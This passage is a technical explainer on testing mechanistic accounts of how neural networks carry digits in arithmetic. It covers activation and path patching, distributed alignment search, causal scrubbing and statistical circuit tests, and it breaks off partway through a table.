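| Patched position | After blocks 0 and 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction slot of column 3 | at most 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
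| Any other position | at most 0.11 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

This is good evidence that the slot holds something that determines the digit, and that the network builds it up over several layers. The network could still restore the original carry by reading the rest of the problem in the one layer left after block 4, but it rarely does.

A patch after block 5 would not show this. Block 5 is the last block, so the vector at the slot completely determines the digit, and replacing it must transfer the donor's answer whatever method the network uses. The researchers therefore treat patches there only as a check that the procedure works.

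The same caution applies to a comparison they use to justify matching, whose figures don't show where the network holds the carry. For column 4, with every layer patched, the digit became the predicted one in 85% to 95% of cases with matched donors. When they instead used the average activation of all donors with a carry of 5, regardless of column sum, the score was about 10%. Matching does matter for this measure, but patching every layer includes the last block, so any network that usually gets the donor right should score high with matched donors. The average is the same vector for every receiving problem, so it probably produces much the same digit each time and agrees with the prediction about one time in ten.

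### Is it the carry or the column result?

Matching on the column sum also creates the ambiguity seen with the 247 + 325 donor. If the receiving problem and the donor both have a column sum of 43, the answer digit is 8 whether the patch moves a carry of 5 or a column result of 48. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using donors whose column sums end in a different digit from the receiving problem's.

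With a donor whose column sum is 46 and whose carry is 5, the four cases give different digits again. The digit stays at 3 if nothing moves, and becomes 8 if the carry moves, 6 if the column sum moves (46 + 10 = 56), or 1 if the column result moves (46 + 5 = 51). Since the patch replaces the whole vector, the digit could also become 1 if the slot holds the carry and the column sum side by side.

After block 3, the activations form a ring ordered by carry and are not yet grouped by answer digit, which suggests that the patch moves the carry rather than the answer digit. But the plot shows only the main directions in the activations, so it can miss other information that the patch also moves.

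They also varied the difference between the two carries. If the receiving problem's carry is larger than the donor's by $\Delta$, the digit should fall by $\Delta$, wrapping around from 0 to 9. This happened in column 3 in 95% to 100% of cases for every difference they tried, averaged over two of the networks. This shows that the slot holds more than whether the carry is large or small. A difference of 10 is uninformative, however, because the digit would be the same whether or not the carry moved.

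It isn't clear why these scores are higher than the 84% above. The researchers patched the slot in every block except the last, which they describe as equivalent to patching it after block 4. The second test averages two networks and measures the shift from the digit before patching, which may account for some of the gap.

Column 7 has no products of its own, so its carry-in is its answer digit. Its perfect transfer score in all three networks is therefore not evidence that the networks hold a carry separately from the answer.

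For column 4, patching the column's own slot had no effect up to block 3. After blocks 2 and 3, the patch worked best at the slot for column 5, where it changed the digit in column 4 to the predicted one in 36% to 39% of cases. The network writes the highest digit first, so the slot for column 5 comes just before the slot for column 4. The carry into column 5 also depends on the carry into column 4. After block 4, patching the slot for column 4 succeeded in 15% of cases. The researchers conclude that the network assembles the carry into column 4 at the slot for column 5, then passes it to the slot for column 4.

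An account that placed the column 4 carry at its own slot after block 3 would be wrong about the location but right that the network uses a carry-like value. The relay is plausible, but the scores are low enough that the value may be split between positions. Patching both slots together would help settle this. The researchers note that patching one position tests whether that position is *sufficient* to change the digit, so a failure doesn't mean the carry is absent there.

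The networks' remaining errors, mostly in columns 3 and 4, were almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, but so would a small error in the digit itself, because the networks arrange the digits in a circle too.

### Patching one connection

Patching a position changes what every later part can read there. To test whether the carry travels from one particular part to another, researchers use *path patching*, which alters only that connection. In the illustrative adder, the account says that the first MLP layer works out the carry state of the units and that a second-layer head takes it to the second "=". The procedure has four steps:

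1. Run 243 + 325 and save all activations.
2. Run 267 + 325 and save the sender's output, here the MLP layer's output at the second number's units digit.
3. Run 243 + 325 with the donor's sender output in place, holding all other parts that could pass the change on to the receiver at their values from step 1. Save what the receiver, here the head, now computes.
4. Run 243 + 325 once more with nothing altered except the receiver's output, which takes the value from step 3.

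If the connection transmits the carry, the answer becomes 578. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, this is an interchange intervention that uses the result of another one. They note that simpler versions hold nothing fixed in step 3, so the receiver may also respond to changes that reach it indirectly. Path patching from the slot for column 5 to the slot for column 4 would directly test the relay in the multiplication network.

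The base-conversion networks of Darade and Thorat show how partial the effect of one connection can be. In the second-layer replacement described earlier, with donors that asked for a different digit position, the three networks responded as follows:

| Network | Donor's answer | Original answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Third | 43% | 45% | 12% |

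The replacement at every layer almost always worked, so the low score in the third network is not evidence that it does not use this token. It seems to read more of the information at other layers.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used path patching to trace a different "+1". They gave the language model Gemma-2 9B example sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and then asked for 3 + 3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7. They transplanted activations from a run with ordinary sums and measured how far this moved the model back towards 6. If $F$ is the model's score for 6 minus its score for 7, the effect is

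$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where "altered" and "ordinary" are the unpatched runs with each kind of example. An $r$ of 0 means no change and −100% a complete return to ordinary addition. The same formula would work for a carry, with the scores for tens digits of 6 and 7. It picks up effects too small to change the answer, which is useful for finding parts but is weaker evidence than a changed answer.

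Ten heads had a direct effect of more than 2%, and one reached −27%. Ye and colleagues then made that head the receiver and found three earlier heads that write to it. With the four example sums they used in this search, the model got only 33% of the problems right, so many of the runs had no correct "+1" to trace. The follow-up test, which used sixteen examples and had 86% accuracy, is more convincing. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with those from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

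The same six heads also matter when the examples show addition in base 8, where a carry arises at 8 instead of 10. Gemma still mostly gave the base-10 answer. When the units digits summed to 10 or more, for example, it gave the uncorrected base-10 answer in 83 of 100 problems, and in all 100 when the heads' outputs were replaced with those from a base-10 run. The heads therefore seem to supply the few corrections Gemma makes, though not reliably.

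### Introducing a carry in language models

In the proposed explanation of the adders above, the carry is stored separately. *Modular Arithmetic* tested whether the carry is instead stored with the digit that produces it. Its main models, OLMo 2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, write a three-digit number as a single token, so they must determine all three digits at once.

For each decimal place, the researchers selected the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs in that place. In the middle and late layers, they replaced one group's activations with those from another problem, the donor. If the receiving problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor is 261 + 512 = 773, replacing the units group's activations should give 573.

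In Llama 3 8B, replacing a group changed the model's top answer to the predicted one in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The effects are selective but far from complete. When the researchers replaced the units group, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points on average. The predicted answer gained 31 of those points, and an answer with both the donor's units and tens gained 11. About 30 points went to answers that can't be formed from the digits of the two original answers, which suggests that the patch also did some damage.

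None of these problems had a carry. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs for each of two designs, the donor did have one:

| Receiving problem ← donor problem | Group replaced | Answer if only the digit moves | Answer if its carry moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 + 231 = 578 ← 347 + 415 = 762 | Units | 572 | 582 |
| 347 + 231 = 578 ← 347 + 482 = 829 | Tens | 528 | 628 |

In both designs, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, much more than the answer with the carry. This is evidence against the idea that these neurons also pass the carry to the next place. The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably does that.

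That conclusion is plausible, but the way they selected the neurons makes it more likely from the start. They chose the groups using only problems without carries, so the selection didn't favour neurons that respond to a carry. They also left out the attention heads. The result shows that the carry doesn't transfer with these groups, but not where it is. The reverse test would be worth running, with 347 + 415 = 762 as the receiving problem and 347 + 231 = 578 as the donor. The answer should be 768 if the carry has its own mechanism and 758 if it transfers with the units group.

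No study of language models has yet found an internal representation that researchers can alter so that the digit changes, the carry follows correctly and the rest of the answer stays intact. Dalton therefore questions whether the circuits found so far reflect how the models add. An incomplete account of the circuits would also lead to this failure, because neurons can determine a digit without being involved in the carry.

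The size of the patched part matters here too. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and its hundreds group made up 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer on average. Replacing this group raised the probability of the donor's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points. The researchers call this result somewhat trivial because they had replaced most of what the MLP layers compute.

### Controls, and what counts against the account

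A changed answer supports the account only if other transplants leave the answer alone.

| Control | What the account predicts | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same carry, such as 261 + 325 for 243 + 325 | Still 568 | The activation holds the digit sum or another value |
| Same donor, but an unrelated position or head | Still 568 | The named part isn't special |
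| Digits that the carry doesn't affect | Same hundreds and units digits as before | The patch moves more than a carry, or does damage |

Quirke and colleagues ran the first control on their adders. The last control needs a donor whose other digits differ from the receiving problem's. The donor 267 + 325 = 592 has the same hundreds digit as 568, so it can't show whether that digit was transferred too. A donor such as 467 + 325 = 792 works because its hundreds digit is different.

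*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its transplants with two controls. One patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit at the same positions. The other patches the proposed heads, but from a donor that follows the same rule with entirely different tokens. In that test, the matched donor has to do better than the donor with different tokens. A carry from 267 + 325, by contrast, should have the same effect as a carry from a problem that shares none of its digits. If it doesn't, the activation probably holds something more specific than a carry.

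Some outcomes count clearly against an account. If the tens digit regularly becomes 8 or 9, the activation doesn't hold only the carry, contrary to the account. If donors with the same carry change the answer just as often as donors with a different one, the effect isn't specific to the carry. If an unrelated position works equally well, the position given in the account isn't a special place for the carry. Frequent answers outside the four predicted ones are harder to interpret, because they may only mean that the transplanted activation doesn't fit the rest of the run.

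If the patch is known to work and the answer doesn't change at all, that is evidence against the claim that this activation controls the carry by itself. The last-block check in the multiplication study helps show whether the patch works, because if even that patch fails to transfer the donor's answer, there is a mistake in the procedure. If it succeeds, the researcher should still try both directions and, as with ablation, test all suspected sources together before concluding that the network doesn't use the carry there.

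A failed patch can leave many explanations open. For the unsuccessful patches of Olmo-3-7B described earlier, Dalton considers that the carry may be spread out or encoded nonlinearly, that the patch may be in the wrong place, or that the model may not use a carry of the assumed kind.

Copying *written* reasoning between the two versions of the model had a much clearer effect. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but the early version's written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. When given that faulty reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. Both versions evidently rely on the written text, which may be one reason patching a few activations had so little effect.

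## How can a carry spread over many neurons be found and tested?

The transplants described so far exchanged distinct units, such as one head's output, a group of neurons or the whole vector at one position. A network may instead store its carry as small changes to hundreds of neurons that also hold the digit sum. Patching the whole vector then transfers both values, and patching one neuron transfers a small part of each.

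### A carry in two neurons

Suppose an adder stores the digit sum $s$ of the tens column and its carry-in $c$ in just two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8s - 3c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6s + 4c$$

Later layers recover the digit sum $s$ as $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ and the carry $c$ as $(0.8h_2 - 0.6h_1)/5$, then add the two. In this example, the receiving problem is 243 + 325 ($s = 6$, $c = 0$) and the donor is 267 + 325 ($s = 8$, $c = 1$).

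| Taken from the donor | Neuron values | Digit sum recovered | Carry recovered | Result for the tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 and 3.6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First neuron | 3.4 and 3.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Second neuron | 4.8 and 8.8 | 9.1 | 0.8 | about 10 |
| Both neurons | 3.4 and 8.8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Carry direction only | 1.8 and 7.6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If the network stores a separate carry, the output should be 7, and only the last transplant produces that result. This transplant replaces the activation's component along the direction (−0.6, 0.8) with the donor's and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

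*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A two-neuron network outputs "true" exactly when both of its inputs are true. Swapping one neuron's value between runs doesn't have the same effect as swapping one input, but swapping one coordinate does once the axes are rotated by 20 degrees. A researcher who patched only single neurons would have rejected a correct explanation.

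### Learning the directions

In a real network nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it. Let $h_r$ and $h_d$ be the activations of the receiving problem and the donor, each with $d$ numbers, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* writes it, the patched activation is

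$$h' = h_r + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_r)$$

The term $R^\top h$ gives an activation's coordinates along the $k$ directions, so the formula exchanges those coordinates and nothing else. The search has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a value of $k$, and start with random directions.
2. Run the network on a receiving problem and a donor, and save both activations.
3. Put $h'$ in place of $h_r$ and let the later layers run.
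4. Compare the output with the answer that the account predicts, and adjust $R$ to make that answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, freeze $R$ and measure the interchange accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

When $k = d$, this is ordinary patching of the whole vector. When $k = 1$, it resembles steering along a probe's direction, except that the new value comes from the donor and the direction is trained for its effect on the answer. Training pushes $R$ towards the account's predictions, so only the last step tests the account.

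Geiger and colleagues got 100% interchange accuracy on two tasks, but the subspaces they found held different kinds of information. In one task, a network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, and the subspaces held the result of comparing the items in each pair. In the other, a language model judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The researchers could split that subspace into one part for each word, so it held the two words and not the relation between them. A subspace that transfers a carry perfectly might likewise hold the two units digits rather than the carry itself. One could test this by searching inside it for a smaller subspace that transfers one digit alone.

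### The benchmark's carry task

*MIB* includes a test of this kind for the carry from the units to the tens when adding numbers with up to two digits. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, which gets 96% of such sums right, and Gemma-2 2B, which gets 65%.

The designers compared DAS, with $k = 16$ and about 30,000 training examples, with four alternatives. The simplest exchanges the whole vector. The other three use a learned mask to select which coordinates to exchange. These coordinates are single neurons, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation using only a few of its many features. They tried every layer at two token positions and kept the better position for each layer.

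Half of the donors are random. The others always have the opposite carry but the same units digit in the answer, such as 11 + 71 = 82 for 17 + 75 = 92. (The main text describes these donors as leaving the carry unchanged, but its own example and the appendix show that they change it.)

The table gives interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from Muratore and Mathis, who ran the same task with 16 random directions and with their own method. They note that the arithmetic scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The scores here match the latest version.

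| Exchanged | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| DAS directions | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Random directions | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Muratore and Mathis's directions | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

A patch with no effect should score about 25%, as the random directions do, because it is right on about half of the random donors, whose carry happens to agree, and on none of the opposite-carry donors. A patch that moves the donor's *whole answer* should score about 50%, because it gives the predicted number with every opposite-carry donor but almost never with a random one. For 17 + 75 with the opposite-carry donor 11 + 71, for example, the account predicts 7 + 1 = 8 in the tens and 2 in the units, which is 82,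 the donor's own answer. With such donors, moving the whole answer therefore gives the same result as moving the carry.

The best DAS score for Llama, 65%, is above both. But this is an average over the two sets of donors, and it could come from 80% on the opposite-carry donors and 50% on the random ones. A patch with no effect also gets 50% on the random donors. The benchmark's designers looked at the two sets separately as well. With opposite-carry donors, Llama's middle layers seemed to hold the carry at the last token, but with random donors the designers report "a total failure". They conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

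So testing on unseen pairs isn't enough if the unseen pairs share a flaw with the training pairs.

The search method probably didn't cause the failure. On a multiple-choice task, DAS found the position of the correct option in the same two models, scoring 93% and 91% at the best layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to look for the *sum* of two numbers up to 100. Sixteen directions at the last token, just after MLP layer 18, transferred the sum with close to 100% accuracy.

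The benchmark's designers suggest that these models may have no separate carry, or may store it in a form that straight directions can't capture. The first explanation seems more likely for Llama, because *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model represents sums on circles with periods such as 10 and 100. A position on a circle of period 100 already gives the last two digits, so a carry between them isn't necessary.

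### Declaring two answers

Training DAS requires an algorithm that computes the predicted answer for every pair. Muratore and Mathis need only the possible answers, which for 47 + 28 are 75 with the carry and 65 without it. The model's probabilities then show how strongly it favours one over the other.

Training pairs each problem with a random donor and adjusts the directions until the receiving run favours the answer with or without a carry, whichever the donor's run favours. If the donor is 31 + 42, the model strongly favours 73 (no carry) over 83, so the exchange should change a receiving problem's answer from 75 to 65. The researchers acknowledge that this saves little work for a carry, because writing down the two possible sums already requires solving the problem.

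On the benchmark, the method does about as well as DAS, a little better on Gemma and a little worse on Llama. One of its low scores may understate its effect. At layer 19 of Gemma, accuracy was 46% when the model had to write the whole predicted number, but 71% when the researchers only checked which of the two declared sums it ranked higher. They conclude that the carry moves, but that the model then often writes a number that is neither sum.

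That may be right. However, if these were the benchmark's usual pairs, a patch that moved the donor's answer could score about 75% on the second measure by getting all the opposite-carry pairs right and, by chance, half of the random ones. Training on random donors does make this shortcut less rewarding, but separate scores for the two sets of donors would help settle the question.

They also tried to set the carry without a donor, by training a controller to push the activation along the learned directions towards a requested sum. At layer 21 of Gemma, the model wrote the requested sum in 64% of cases, or 75% when training also kept probability on the two declared sums. Transplants from donors, through directions trained without the controller, succeeded in only 51% of cases, where chance is 50%.

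The controller is an improvement for steering a model, but the 51% matters more for testing an explanation, because a donor's coordinates are what the model itself computes when there is a carry, and here they had no reliable effect. Changing the answer with these directions is not evidence that the model keeps its carry there.

### Steering through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that even a successful transplant can mislead, because the learned directions may act through a normally inactive pathway.

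Suppose $u$ and $v$ are two directions at right angles in an adder's activation. The value along $u$ is 4 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Later layers add half the value along $v$ to the tens digit, but that value is always 0 on ordinary problems. Later layers get the carry from a third direction.

Exchanging $u$ alone changes nothing because no later layer uses it, and exchanging $v$ alone changes nothing because the donor and the receiving problem both have 0 there. But when the donor has a carry and the receiving problem doesn't, exchanging the coordinate along the diagonal, $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, turns the donor's extra 4 along $u$ into 2 along $u$ and 2 along $v$. The tens digit then rises by 1, as the account predicts, and the reverse exchange lowers it by 1. The diagonal gets a perfect score although the network never uses it to pass on a carry, and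 DAS can select it because training rewards only the right output.

One check is to split the learned direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, and to exchange only the part that affects them. In the example, the effect then disappears.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the argument. They show that explanations most people would consider good can also count as illusions under the proposed definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The first point is a fair warning against rejecting a direction just because part of it doesn't affect later layers, since a network could easily represent its carry along such a direction. A researcher can directly measure whether the part that does affect later layers also differs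 between ordinary problems with and without a carry, which is what matters for an account of the carry. Muratore and Mathis list the unused pathway among the limitations of their own method.

### When the map can do the arithmetic

DAS searches along straight directions, so if the carry has a curved code, a non-linear map might find it where DAS fails. *MIB* expresses the hope that more complex features will do better on its carry task. But a map with no restrictions can make almost any proposed explanation pass the test.

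If the map can be any reversible function that splits an activation into a "carry" coordinate and a remainder, it can assign each problem whatever carry the account calls for, as long as different problems produce different activations. A test might then combine the remainder of 243 + 325 with the carry coordinate of 267 + 325. No ordinary problem has this combination, so the data don't determine which activation the reverse map should return for it. Training can make the map return the activation of 253 + 325, and the network will then answer 578, as the account predicts. The map supplied the carry in this case, so the result doesn't show that the network has one.

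The same method also works for a false account, such as one in which a column carries whenever its digits sum to 7 or more. The map can return an activation that produces whatever answer that account predicts.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy with untrained, randomly weighted language models on the task of naming the recipient, though these models can't do the task.

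Muratore and Mathis keep their map linear for this reason. But a failed linear search doesn't rule out a carry with a curved code. A possible compromise is to allow one specific curved form, such as an angle on a ring, chosen before the search.

### Checking a learned carry

The subspace should be limited in size as well as form. A carry in the addition of two numbers has only two values, so a single direction can hold it. Sixteen directions in Llama-3.1 8B amount to about 65,000 adjustable numbers (16 × 4,096), so other values could easily be moved along with the carry. Researchers should report the accuracy for each number of directions $k$, starting from 1, alongside the accuracy for $k$ random directions.

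The test problems should include kinds absent from training. For the carry into the hundreds, one could train only on problems whose tens digits sum to 10 or more, or to 8 or less, and then test on cascades such as 147 + 255. Directions that encode only whether the tens digits sum to at least 10 would fail on these cascades.

Muratore and Mathis ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions. They trained directions for the position of the correct option on questions labelled with capital letters, then changed the labels. With lowercase letters, the model chose the donor's option in every pair. When the receiving question had digit labels, it did so in only 45% to 49% of pairs, compared with about 32% without a patch. Yet the model answers 95% of such questions correctly on its own. The directions evidently encode the position, but with digit labels the model also relies on something else.

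*Arithmetic in the Wild* also transplanted sums between tasks. Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give February, the 14th month counting from January. Llama gave the expected month, weekday or hour in at least 40% of cases. This is good evidence that the directions hold a number that the model uses in several tasks, because DAS was trained on each task separately.

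Two further checks show how well the search does without a carry to find. The first runs the search on an untrained copy of the network. The copy gets almost no sums right, so this run has to include the pairs that a benchmark would normally filter out. The second runs the search for a false account, for example by training the directions on fixed random labels instead of the carry, as in control tests for probes. If either search does nearly as well as the real one, the score is not evidence for the account. Muratore and Mathis compare their directions with random ones, but they report neither check for the carry.

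It also matters whether the rest of the activation still holds the carry. Exchanging everything except the learned directions cannot settle this, because the misleading diagonal can pass that test too. Suppose 243 + 325 receives the exchanged values from 267 + 325. Under the proposed account, the tens digit should become 8, from the donor's digit sum of 8 and the receiving problem's carry of 0. Exchanging the whole activation raises the tens digit from 6 to 9, and the diagonal accounts for 1 of those 3. If later layers simply add up what they receive, exchanging everything except the diagonal therefore raises the digit by 2, which also gives 8.

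A second, more informative search uses the same training but allows only directions at right angles to the ones already found. If it fails, a carry can probably be transplanted from that activation only through the first set of directions. In the example with the diagonal, the second search would succeed because the real carry is still there. Success can also mean that the network stores two copies of the carry. If so, removing both at once should have a larger effect than removing either alone.

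## Does the account explain the whole network?

An account can pass a test on each of its steps and still be wrong about many answers. The account of the illustrative three-digit adder has four steps. If each step matches the network on 95% of problems, and the mismatches fall on different problems, all four steps match on only 80%. Quirke and colleagues needed twenty lines for their five-digit adder, and with that many steps, the same error rate could leave no problem on which every step matches.

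Tests on single steps don't show this build-up. A transplant of the carry into the hundreds, for example, uses a carry that the network computed, so mistakes in the account's earlier steps don't affect the result. The rest of the network also keeps running during the test, so the test doesn't reveal whether the account leaves out a head that supplies a second copy of the carry or one that corrects rare mistakes.

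### Keeping only the named parts

The most direct remedy is to destroy everything that the account doesn't mention. Call each attention head or MLP layer at one token position a node. The test has five steps:

1. List the nodes that the account names.
2. Run the network on many problems and save the average output of every other node.
3. Run new problems with these averages in place, while the named nodes compute as usual.
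4. Do the reverse, replacing the named nodes with their averages and keeping the rest.
5. Repeat step 3 with random sets of nodes of the same size.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the results of steps 3 and 4 on a common scale. If $m$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{named nodes only}) - m(\text{no nodes})}{m(\text{all nodes}) - m(\text{no nodes})}$$

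$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but the named nodes}) - m(\text{no nodes})}{m(\text{all nodes}) - m(\text{no nodes})}$$

A perfect account has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose an adder gets every tens digit right when intact and 10% right when all nodes are set to their averages. If the named nodes alone get 91% right, faithfulness is 0.9. If the network without them gets 19% right, completeness is 0.1.

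An account can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for the neurons behind a single predicted word in each of 16 short prompts. With 20 neurons per prompt, the kept neurons gave the word an average of 1.01 times its probability in the full network, and removing them cut that probability to a median of 12% of its normal value. But for some prompts, a small set of neurons reproduced the prediction, yet removing it left much of the probability intact, which suggests that other pathways support the same word. An adder with two carry heads would show this pattern if the account included only one of them.

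The choice of replacement matters here too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that averages led to much more complete circuits than values from a matched prompt. In one task, both prompts of each pair contained the same variable name, so a circuit could leave out the part that copies the name and still score well. Similarly, an account of an adder could leave out the heads that add the digits and still score well if the replacement values came from problems with the same digit sums, because those values would supply the right sums.

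Random sets of connections are an easy comparison to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and all 75 ranked above the random sets. A random set usually breaks the route from the input to the output somewhere, so beating it shows only that the account includes a working route.

A more serious weakness is that keeping only the named parts tests the account's list of parts but not its description of what they do. An account that swapped the roles of two heads would get the same score.

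### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that also covers the roles. If an activation represents only the carry into the hundreds, one should be able to replace it with its value from any other problem with the same carry. If the account treats an activation as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any problem. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements the account permits, drawing them at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

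For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 = 402 in the illustrative adder, it would work like this:

1. The digit depends on a digit sum of 3 and a carry-in of 1. For the digit sum, draw a random problem whose hundreds digits sum to 3, such as 219 + 106.
2. For the carry-in, draw a random problem with a carry into the hundreds, such as 368 + 471. Its tens digits sum to 13 and its units digits to 9, so the carry state is 1 in the tens and 0 in the units.
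3. Draw further problems that share these states, such as 290 + 131 for the tens and 412 + 324 for the units, and take the two activations from their runs.
4. Fill every input that the account treats as irrelevant with values from random problems.
5. Let the second-layer heads compute the carry-in from these values and the final MLP layer add it. The hundreds digit should still be 4.

None of the activations in the scrubbed run now comes from 147 + 255. In that problem, the carry started in the units and passed through the tens, where the digits add to 9, but in the scrubbed run it starts in the tens. Unlike a transplant, which tests whether the answer changes as predicted, this procedure tests whether the answer stays the same under every change that, according to the account, should not affect it.

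If $L$ is the loss, the share of performance recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where "shuffled" means that the right answers have been randomly reassigned among the problems.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the account, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and a third head checks the nesting. Every version the researchers tested included this claim and added details of how some or all of the heads get their information. The account recovered 88% of performance with details for the first two heads, 84% with details for the third, and 72% with details for all three. Each added detail permits more replacements, and the full account combined activations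 from up to 51 inputs. The researchers concluded that it misses some pathways or slightly misidentifies some of the values.

They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A appears again. This account recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after they let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and made a few similar changes.

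These percentages depend on how specific the account is. An account consisting only of "the network turns the digits into the answer" allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% while explaining nothing. It is therefore fair to compare percentages only between similarly detailed accounts.

A false account can also score well if it includes the wrong one of two values that nearly always agree, such as the carry into the hundreds and whether the tens digits sum to at least 10. The test set therefore needs plenty of cascades, as it does for probes.

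Leaving part of the network out of an account can even raise the account's score. Suppose one part of a network applies a shortcut and another part suppresses the shortcut on problems where it fails. On problems where the shortcut works, the suppressing part only hinders it, so an account that omits this part scores better than it should. The researchers propose letting an opponent add details to the account to see whether its score falls.

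Few accounts have done well by this standard. *Weight-sparse transformers* reports that its circuits are not fully faithful in this sense, even though the networks were trained to be easy to interpret. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote that the method had mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. The developer also wrote that they knew of no very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. In the same discussion, however, another researcher reported that accounts of small modular-addition networks had held up quite well, so accounts of arithmetic networks have some chance of passing such a strict test.

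### Testing a circuit statistically

Causal scrubbing gives a score but no standard for what counts as high. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Their circuits are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers.

| Test | What a good circuit should do |
|---|---|
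| Equivalence | Running alone, it outscores the full network on about half of the inputs (40% to 60%) |
| Independence | Once it is gone, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full network's scores |
| Minimality | Removing any of its connections matters more than removing one from a random path added to it |
| Sufficiency | It matches the full network better than at least 90% of random circuits do |
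| Partial necessity | Removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit does, at least 90% of the time |

The sufficiency test, for example, has four steps:

1. Run the circuit alone and measure how far its scores are from the full network's.
2. Do the same for 100 random circuits of a chosen size.
3. Count how many random circuits do worse.
4. Work out how likely such a count would be if the true share were only 90%, and accept the circuit if the probability is below 5%. This requires at least 96 of the 100.

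A circuit passes each of the first three tests in the table if the researchers find no significant evidence against it. Passing is easier with a small set of inputs, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

They ran the tests on six circuits, none of which adds numbers. Two are in transformers compiled from known code, so the true circuit is known, and both passed the first three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one that completes documentation for Python functions passed only minimality. The circuits for naming the recipient in a sentence and for choosing a later year passed none of the three.

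The last two circuits are still far better than chance, matching the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. They also contained many connections they didn't need, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% from the naming circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little effect.

In these two tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone when the replacement values came from similar sentences. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality by itself.

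The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the full network, but not by how much. An adder circuit that got every long cascade wrong could easily pass, because long cascades appear in only a few random problems. Each cascade length therefore needs its own test.

### Comparing the steps as well as the answers

All of these tests use the network's output to judge an account. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare the account with the network at intermediate stages. For each stage $i$ of the network, the researcher supplies two rules. A reading rule $R_i$ turns the activation into the account's value, much as a probe does, and a writing rule $W_i$ turns a value back into a typical activation.

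Let $N_{\le i}(x)$ be the activation after stage $i$ on problem $x$, and let $N_{>i}$ be the rest of the network. Let $A_i$ be the account's step $i$, and $A_{\le i}(x)$ the value that the account computes from the problem alone in its first $i$ steps. The paper sets four conditions, which it calls axioms:

| | One step, starting from the network's own state | All steps so far, starting from the problem |
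|---|---|---|
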